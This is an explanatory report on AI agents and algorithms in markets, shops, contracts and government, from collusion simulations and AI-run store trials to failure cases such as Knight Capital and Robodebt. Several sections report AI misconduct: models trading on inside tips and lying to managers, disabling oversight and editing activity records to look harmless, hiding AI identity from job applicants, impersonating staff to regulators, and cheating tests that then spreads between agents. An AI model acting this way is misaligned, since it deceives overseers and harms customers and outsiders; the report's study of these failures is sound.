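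The result gives some support to Rajan's concern about AI systems that all act alike. Thirty programs, each with its own table, learned to withdraw together because they had experienced the same defaults, though small differences in their information were enough to keep some of them from withdrawing. The evidence on language models is narrower, since Anand and colleagues used only one. Withdrawals were also less common when the researchers removed all mention of funds and investors from the prompt and called the choices A and B, so the results depend partly on wording.

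### Language models that set prices and trade

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues had language models set prices for competing firms over repeated rounds. The models reached prices above the competitive level without the long training that Q-learning requires. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of the models' instructions affected how high prices rose.

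Collusion may be harder to sustain between systems of different kinds. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes an experiment that paired a fully trained Q-learning program with a DeepSeek language model. The program kept learning in one condition but not in the other. Each condition had 10 runs of up to 1,000 rounds. Lasting collusion emerged in none of them, even though the language model wrote that it wanted to keep the market stable. Ten runs cannot rule out occasional collusion, because if one run in five led to collusion on average, ten runs would still show none about 11% of the time.

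Sellers can also profit from flaws in the agents that buy from them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of language-model shoppers. Consumers lost out, even though the platform and sellers had not agreed to collude. Bansal and colleagues found that every model they tested tended to take the first offer, a bias that sellers could learn to exploit.

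Language models seem less prone than people to price bubbles in at least one kind of market. In a classic laboratory experiment, people trade an asset whose true value they can work out, yet they often push its price far above that value before it crashes. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with language models, both in markets with a single model and in markets where several competed. Prices generally stayed near the true value. This is encouraging, but real shares have no agreed true value, so a model trading them has much less to base its prices on.

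Contests with real money are more realistic but provide little evidence of skill. From October 17 to November 3, 2025, the research firm Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade six cryptocurrencies without human oversight. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost money, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which lost more than 60%. Each model had only one account, and if each account independently had an even chance of making a profit, at least one of the six would do so 98% of the time. The losses show that an operator who gave one of these models full control could lose most of the money within weeks.

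### Trading on a tip and hiding it

In 2023, the testing organisation Apollo Research asked GPT-4 to manage a simulated share portfolio and put it under pressure to perform. The model then received a tip about an unannounced merger. Although its instructions made clear that management disapproved of insider trading, it often bought the shares. When it did, it usually gave its manager a different reason for the purchase. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

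Later tests found concealment in newer models too. As Brunnermeier recounts, Meinke and colleagues reported in 2024 that some models disabled a means of oversight and denied it when questioned. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. These were computing tasks set up with unusual freedoms or pressures, so we can't infer from them how often a current model would trade on a tip. But the results are a reason for operators to check an agent's orders against the information it received instead of relying on its own explanation.

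### Learning to profit from market stress

The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn that they make more money during market stress, and then act to cause it. Neither the collusion experiments nor the simulated run on the fund shows this behavior. The programs in the collusion experiments profit by trading quietly, and the programs that caused the run lost money from it. Automated trading has contributed to real crashes, including the Flash Crash of May 2010, but a crash can happen even if no program has learned to cause one for profit.

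The closest evidence comes from a later simulation by the collusion study's team, which Dou (2026) presented in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. It adds investors who buy because the price has been rising, and gives the informed programs a planning module that estimates how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. When enough of the other investors chase the price, the programs learn to buy together, push the price above the asset's value and then sell out together. Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the programs profit at the expense of the investors who follow the price. His slides describe the end of the cycle as a ["crash-like reversal"]. This kind of pump-and-dump scheme comes from the later paper, although Brunnermeier credits the earlier collusion paper with it.

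The programs overcame two problems that do not arise in ordinary collusion. Once the price is very high, each program has a reason to abandon the plan and sell first. And if one does not join in at the start, no large bubble forms, so there is little way to punish it.

This simulation shows that programs can learn to create instability and profit from it, which is the core of the Bank's warning. The simulated market had one artificial asset and plenty of investors to exploit. Nobody appears to have shown this with language models or in a real market. Showing that the stress can spread through banks and funds would be a further step.

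### Long training and simple markets

One objection is that no firm would let a program lose money for as long as these programs need to learn. In the experiments by Dou and colleagues, training took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second during normal trading hours, that would take from three years to more than 8,000 years. At 1,000 rounds per second, it would take from less than a day to about eight and a half years.

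One published reply is that firms can train their algorithms in advance. Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them with real money. The researchers' own longest experiments took about six hours on 400 processor cores. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) likewise uses a pricing program that had finished learning before the experiment began. It cites a finding that 27% of companies selling automatic pricing tools say their algorithms are self-learning, and points out that a firm could also write the punishing rule by hand. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) adds that securities dealers trade so often that their algorithms might start colluding much sooner than those of online shops. Language models avoid the problem because their developers have already trained them.

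These replies address the time needed, but a program that learned in advance to collude with copies of itself may face different programs once it is in use. The Q-learning program paired with a language model failed to collude, which suggests that learned collusion does not always transfer.

A more serious objection is that the markets are too simple. Dou and colleagues addressed this by varying their set-up. Collusion survived when the market maker was also a Q-learning program and when the traders learned at different speeds, and it grew stronger when the traders could see more of the market's history. Other simulations are more sensitive to design. *Q-Learning and Algorithmic Market Making* (Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks, 2025) found that whether market makers' prices are competitive depends on how the researcher sets up the algorithm. The most basic version set prices so cautiously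 that it was unfit for trading.

*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reviews research that traces collusion to the way a Q-learning program updates its estimate only for the action it has just taken. In one model, researchers proved that collusion cannot arise if the program updates its estimates for all actions. A real trading firm can often estimate what a larger order would have earned, so its programs might compete harder than the simulated ones.

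Goldstein argues that these experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because an algorithm cannot detect whether it is in a laboratory. That is true of a Q-learning table but less true of language models, some of which behave differently when they detect a test. The argument also does not settle the objection that the simulated market may not resemble a real one.

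Outside finance, Assad and colleagues found signs of algorithmic collusion in a real market, among German petrol stations, after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Goldstein explains that a similar study of share trading is difficult because researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

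## Field trials of AI running shops, purchasing and supply chains

Shops are easier to observe than share markets, because whoever sets one up can record every order, price and message. The best-known trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of small businesses. The agents have become better at finding and pricing goods, but neither of the company's two largest ventures, a store and a café, had made a profit by the autumn of 2026.

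### An office shop run by Claude

In early 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, the office's messaging service. Andon Labs staff filled the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

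Claudius was good at finding suppliers, even for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused orders for harmful goods. It lost money because it largely neglected its margins. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking their cost, and the shop's steepest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it paid.

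Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. On an item that costs $8 and sells for $10, that discount would turn a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. After an employee questioned the policy, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, then offered them again within days.

On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic had trained the model and could read its notes, but did not understand what had triggered this behavior.

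By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and technology companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of more than $14,000 and no meaningful profit for any agent, despite regular help from staff. One agent held a "happy hour" during which every item cost $1, including $50 store credits. A customer ordered 1,000 of these credits and paid the $1,000 bill from the resulting $50,000 of credit. The agent cancelled the happy-hour orders only after someone questioned whether it could afford them and it asked Andon Labs for advice.

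### New models, new tools and an AI manager

The office shop did better in its second phase, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had a web browser, software for tracking customers, and an inventory that showed what each item had cost. New instructions made it research a product's price and delivery time before quoting them. A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, became its manager, and a third agent designed branded clothing. Claudius still could not make payments, so every purchase had to go through a human.

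Weeks with losses largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* dates the steady weekly profits from October 2025.

Anthropic counts the compulsory research among the changes that helped most. The AI manager probably did not help. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, which suggests that a copy of a model used to supervise another is likely to miss many of the same mistakes.

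The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the models, tools, instructions and staffing over the same few months. Andon Labs also bought a laser engraver, which made some of the tungsten cubes profitable, and customers grew tired of pressing for discounts, which would have raised profits even with the old model. To separate the causes, the researchers would have needed to run the old model with the new tools in one office and the new model with the old tools in another.

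Both agents still made legal mistakes. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The customer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the price difference in cash. If the price had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed $60. The agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. When Claudius heard that people were stealing from the fridge, it offered an employee $10 an hour to act as its security officer. The offer was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

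The models could probably have described the onion law if asked, but they had trouble noticing that their situation raised a legal question. Similarly, models that draft contracts well can miss the risks in a clause the other side has written.

### A store and a café with human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop selling books, candles and games. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and chose the stock, prices, opening hours and staff. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna did not tell some job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them.

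Pirate Wires reports that Luna had hired three people by August, but their legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. A worker with a complaint can therefore sue an ordinary company, which would be less certain if the AI managed a legal entity of its own.

In August Luna became, as far as Andon Labs knows, the first AI manager to dismiss a human worker. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had responded only with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner.

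Accounts differ on how much Luna runs by itself. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum it was almost as if he ran the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist". In the same interview, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), he said he sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check the back room because he did not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly asked him to pick up a loose coaster that was really an electrical cover. He still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

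By September, the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and the store's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot. The full loss may be about twice the $40,000 drop if Andon Labs pays the rent separately. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or about $41,000 for five and a half months.

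Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in the same month, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, permits, suppliers and recruitment, while human baristas made the coffee. Mona was poor at ordering supplies. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, but on some days ordered bread too late for sandwiches. It also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, 2026).

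By May the café had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken $5,700 in sales. Andon Labs attributed this partly to setup costs, which was reasonable for a month-old café but is less convincing six months later. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many days the AI model costs at least as much as the café takes in, before wages, rent and coffee.

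Neither trial included a comparable human-run business, and few people could make a profit from 10 sales a day. But the results are evidence against the bolder forecasts. In June, Petersson said that AI was already about as good as people at running vending machines and perhaps two years from running something like Walmart (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He also has a commercial interest, since in September his company announced Pion, which lets other firms hand a business over to AI agents.

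### Small sums and forgiving customers

The office trials were in some ways a harsh test of competence. Andon Labs reports that customers usually tried to trick each of its agents several times a day. An agent selling snacks in an accountants' office would face fewer such attempts, so it might well make a profit where Claudius did not.

The same trials were a mild test of risk. Anthropic's employees were playing, and were unlikely to sue if their store credit was cancelled. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal tried harder and talked their machine into giving away its entire stock. But even they had no reason to repeat it, whereas a fraudster who found a trick that worked on one agent would use it in every shop that ran the same agent.

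Close supervision also prevented some of the harm that the trials might have revealed. In 2025 Andon Labs could still read almost every conversation with customers, and a human reviewer stopped an agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms for a vending business. Supervision did not stop the café's agent from impersonating two employees in emails to city regulators during its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Those officials had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and Willison criticises Andon Labs' trials for their effects on outsiders.

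Rare disasters are unlikely to appear in a sample this small. If an agent ruined its operator once in every 100 years of running a shop, a trial of seven machines over six months would have only about a 3% chance of recording such a failure.

Simulations can supply more running time. The Decoder reported that every model had some runs that went badly wrong in Andon Labs' first Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. Typically the agent acted as if a delivery had arrived when it had not, and never recovered. The second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model's score as an average over five runs. Five runs are enough to compare typical performance but too few to measure the chance of ruin, since a model that failed in one run out of ten would get through all five 59% of the time.

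### Bargaining with suppliers inside fixed limits

Automated supplier negotiation, a much narrower task, has produced better results. The best-documented case is Walmart's pilot in Canada with software from Pactum. Van Hoek and colleagues described it in the Harvard Business Review in 2022. The software approached 89 suppliers of goods that Walmart uses rather than resells, and reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. Walmart saved 1.5% on average and got longer payment terms. After extending the system to other countries, Walmart told Bloomberg in 2023 that it was closing deals with about 68% of suppliers, at an average saving of about 3%.

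These figures come from the buyer's side, since some of Van Hoek's co-authors worked for Walmart. The savings figure also excludes part of what suppliers gave up. A supplier that borrows at 8% a year loses about 0.7% of an invoice's value by waiting another 30 days for payment. But Walmart's buyers had no time to negotiate with many of these suppliers, so even a mediocre automated deal could improve on the standard terms.

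Walmart's buyers decided beforehand what the software could ask for and what it could offer in return, such as a longer notice period before Walmart ended a contract. The software then looked for a combination that the supplier would accept. It could not sell a supplier's goods for $1 or invent a contract for onions, because the buyers had allowed neither. These limits probably explain much of the difference from Project Vend. They also make the high agreement rates weak evidence about language models that bargain freely. In simulated negotiations, some of those models revealed their budgets to the seller.

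### How ordering errors grow along a supply chain

Mona's surplus napkins cost the café money but hardly affected its wholesaler. In a chain of firms that each respond to the next firm's orders, a small misjudgement can become much larger. Suppose each firm keeps four weeks of stock and assumes that any change in its sales will last. Each week it orders

order = this week's sales + 4 × change in weekly sales.

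Suppose each business in a supply chain orders what it just sold plus four times the change in its sales. If customers buy 110 units from a shop instead of the usual 100, the shop orders 110 + 4 × 10 = 150. The wholesaler's sales rise by 50, so it orders 150 + 4 × 50 = 350. The manufacturer's sales rise by 250, so it plans to make 350 + 4 × 250 = 1,350. A week later the shop goes back to ordering 110, and the wholesaler, which now has far too much stock, orders nothing. Economists call these growing swings in orders the bullwhip effect.

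Much of the growth disappears if every firm can see what customers are buying. Each firm then knows it needs only 40 more units in stock, so the orders are 150, 190 and 230.

Business schools teach the effect with the "beer game", in which four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each sees only its own stock and incoming orders, and deliveries take weeks. In a 1989 study, the management scholar John Sterman found that human teams ran up costs about ten times higher than necessary. The players took too little account of goods they had ordered but not yet received, and so ordered them again.

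AI agents have made a similar mistake. Andon Labs said Mona ended up with a surplus because its earlier orders no longer fit in the text the model could read at once. According to Lichtenberg, another Andon Labs agent buying supplies for a conference recorded some items as bought when they were not, then ordered everything in a rush the night before.

Better-arranged AI agents can nevertheless beat people at the game. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues reported in the Harvard Business Review in late 2025 that AI agents cut total costs by up to 67% compared with teams of students. The 67% figure comes from the best arrangement they tried, and human teams are easy to beat. Sterman's benchmark was itself a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. A firm that already uses such a rule needs to know whether a language model improves on it, especially when a supplier fails or demand changes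 in a way the rule was not designed to handle.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also pass misconduct on to one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, with the design and analysis of each experiment fixed in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. They were told not to write code aimed at passing that test, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

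When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's last submission, marked as accepted if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat was enough to produce this effect, whereas tacit collusion between simulated traders took millions of rounds to develop.

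The 94% comes from a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which most of the experiments used. In a comparison of several models, gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when it saw no accepted cheats and 86% when it could see one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, although Vaid cites another study in which a different Claude model copied cheats more often than the OpenAI model it was compared with.

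An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the file went on to cheat. The file still showed them code that passed the test. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the file marked the cheat as accepted.

The 7% rate is a poor guide to how a team will behave, which is a danger for an operator who checks agents one by one. If 20 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating, independently of one another, one or two would be expected to cheat, and there is a 77% chance that at least one will. If one agent cheats, an automatic check accepts the result and the other 19 see it, about 18 of them would follow at the rate Vaid measured, even though every agent might have passed its individual test.

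Suppose a purchasing agent needs approval for orders above $500, and splits a $1,200 order into three to avoid asking. The payment system accepts all three, and the company's other purchasing agents can read the record. Vaid's results suggest that some of those agents might split orders too, but he tested only programming, where a cheat is easy to copy. In his tests, the cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, but largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

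Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see, and giving honest agents a way to warn the others before the work is accepted. In purchasing, the hidden test could search for split orders before the payment system confirms them. An operator could also test the whole team by planting an accepted violation in the shared record and counting how many agents copy it. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test that.

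## Case reports of failures in markets, contracts, government and computing

In Andon Labs' trials, a single bad decision rarely cost more than a few thousand dollars, and researchers could read the agent's messages afterwards. Failures in ordinary use have cost far more, and investigators have had to reconstruct them from logs, emails and testimony. In the most expensive cases, the programs followed rules that people had written and could read. The cases involving language models are newer, smaller and less thoroughly investigated.

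### The Flash Crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Shortly before, an investment firm had decided to protect itself against falling shares by selling about $4.1 billion of futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, in the form of 75,000 E-mini contracts. The firm could have given the sale to a broker or managed it by hand. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, which summarises the official findings, it instead used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

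The rule makes sense if heavy trading means many people want to buy. That afternoon, buyers were already scarce, partly because of bad economic news from Europe. High-frequency traders, whose programs usually hold a position for seconds or minutes, bought the first contracts and soon began selling them to one another. The final report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, found that in one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

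All of this trading counted as volume, so the program sold faster. If the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, the rule sells 900 a minute and takes about 83 minutes to sell all 75,000. At 40,000 a minute, it takes about 21 minutes, and the actual sale took about 20. An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange stopped the contracts' price from falling further, but many share prices kept falling, and some shares sold for a penny.

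The regulators' staffs published preliminary findings on May 18 and their final report on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". In 2015 US prosecutors added another possible cause when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but how much he contributed to the crash remains disputed.

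The exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, so an investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while one who had sold it for $20 took the loss. Working out how the many programs had reacted to one another took months, even with complete trading records, although no single program was hard to understand.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. It used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. On August 1, 2012, the router made millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

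A technician failed to install Knight's new code on one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight believed that all eight had the code. The missed server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on.

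When customers' orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server, it kept sending orders to the market without registering that the customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not have. The account that collected these trades had a limit of $2 million, but nothing in the system stopped orders when the account exceeded it.

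Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the trades came from because the same account also held trades from other sources. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the old function. Nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. The SEC faulted the company for fixing only that problem.

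Knight bore most of the loss, though some other traders also got worse prices. It merged with a competitor the following year. Anyone with enough time could have read all of the router's code, but the people responsible for stopping it did not understand it during those 45 minutes. They could have disconnected it from the market without understanding it, but Knight had no guidance on when to do so. A rule the SEC adopted six months after the Flash Crash already required brokers to have controls against such errors.

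### Quoine and the fallback price

The best-known judgment on contracts between programs comes from Singapore and concerns Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker. Quoine used a program that set its offers to buy and sell by copying prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but didn't update the program to match, so the program could no longer read outside prices and stopped making offers. Over the next six days, the list of offers on the exchange emptied.

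The trading firm B2C2 also used the exchange, through software that needed at least one price to start its calculations. The firm's director, Maxime Boonen, had therefore programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, for when there were too few offers to work from. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On April 19, Quoine's platform calculated from the near-empty list that two customers might not be able to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which B2C2 had offered. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the earlier price, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

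Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake. A contract can be void if one party is mistaken about a term and the other knows it, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades at the time. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal therefore asked what Boonen knew when he wrote the program, and what he or anyone running it learned before the trades. B2C2 could have lost if he had known that only a mistaken buyer would accept the price, and had set it to profit from the mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 from unexpected events. Boonen had also lowered the price from 50 bitcoin.

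B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, and the courts left the amount Quoine owed to a separate hearing. The majority also held that the customers had been wrong about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed and would have let Quoine undo the trades, because any trader who saw them would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown".

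The majority relied heavily on the program being "deterministic", which the court defined as always giving the same output for the same input. This definition doesn't separate written rules from learned ones, since developers can make a language model's output repeatable too. The more important fact was that a person had picked the number 10 and could explain why. If a language model had quoted the price, the court could have questioned its developers and found no one who had chosen it.

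Mance's approach would be easier to apply to a language model, since a court can ask what an honest trader would have thought of a price without knowing how a machine produced it. But it would make traders less sure that a completed trade was final. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have "a mind of [their] own". Draft laws on AI agents address whose knowledge should count.

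### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the site correctly stated that passengers could not claim the fare after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets for the outward and return flights and then applied for a refund, which Air Canada refused.

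An Air Canada employee admitted in February 2023 that the airline's chatbot had used "misleading words", but the company still fought the claim. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

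The tribunal awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies and loses money. People often describe the case instead as one in which a company had to honour its chatbot's promise. The difference could matter to other customers, because a passenger who asked the chatbot only after buying a ticket would not have relied on its answer when buying, and would probably have lost the case.

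Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may have been a language model or a set of prewritten answers. The tribunal could decide the case without knowing, because it asked whether the company had taken reasonable care to make the information on its website accurate. Air Canada offered no evidence that it had. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but this one shows that a court can sometimes decide who is liable without an explanation of how the system works.

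### Recent rulings on language models

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether an agreement negotiated by a language-model agent binds the agent's operator. The closest case is from China, where a user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university in June 2025 and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot promised him compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The promise was for 100,000 yuan, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, and Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

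He lost the case. Sixth Tone reports that the court found that an AI system cannot make a binding promise by itself, and that the developer had not authorised it to make promises on the company's behalf. Song and Wang, who date the ruling to December 2025, add that the developer had used common methods to improve accuracy and had warned users about errors. Gowling WLG dates the ruling to January 2026 and notes that neither side appealed.

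The ruling would probably not help a company that tells an agent to buy printer paper and then objects to the price, because that company has authorised the agent to make offers. The developer in Hangzhou had only provided a tool for finding information.

Two other courts have considered who an AI system's actions should be attributed to. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, treated a chatbot's false answers as the conduct of the beauty-treatment company that used it, as Härting explains. The case concerned competition law, and the judgment was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

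In August, a US appeals court ruled in a case about an agent, made by the AI company Perplexity, that shops on Amazon for its users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It called the agent "a tool, not a person" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026). The court was interpreting laws against unauthorised computer access and left questions of contract open.

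### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to look for welfare overpayments. The system compared the income people had reported with their tax records. Staff had previously investigated differences themselves, sometimes by contacting employers, but now recipients had to explain them, often by finding payslips several years old. If they could not, the system usually divided their yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights.

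Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Their income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. They correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the calculation assigns them A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, even though the person owes nothing.

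By 2016 the system could start about 20,000 reviews a week, roughly as many as staff had previously started in a year. Officials expected large savings. According to the royal commission's July 2023 report on the scheme, government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The proposal that went to cabinet still stated that no new legislation was needed.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, found that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and few people learned of the decision because the tribunal did not publish such rulings. In 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar view in a draft opinion, which the department never asked it to finish. The government did not concede in court until November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

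Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. Taxpayers funded the refunds and A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The royal commission into the scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

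Robodebt did not use machine learning, though it often appears in discussions of AI. Its central rule divided annual income by 26. Recipients found the system opaque because the letters did not clearly explain how the department had calculated the debt. Officials had the formula, legal advice and many complaints. A better explanation would have helped recipients, but officials could already have known everything in it.

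### The contracts of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs provides health care to former members of the armed forces. In March 2025, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, known as DOGE, used a language model to find contracts that the department could cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government contracting, wrote the first version of the program on his second day at the department. ProPublica obtained the program and some of its results, and published an investigation that June.

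The program sent the model the beginning of each contract and instructions, and the model labelled contracts it classified as unnecessary "munchable". It applied this label to more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia told ProPublica that he expected people to check the results and that nobody should simply follow his code's output.

According to ProPublica, the model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. A thousand contracts at that price would total $34 billion, which should have raised suspicion. The estimates were unnecessary because the US government publishes the values of its contracts.

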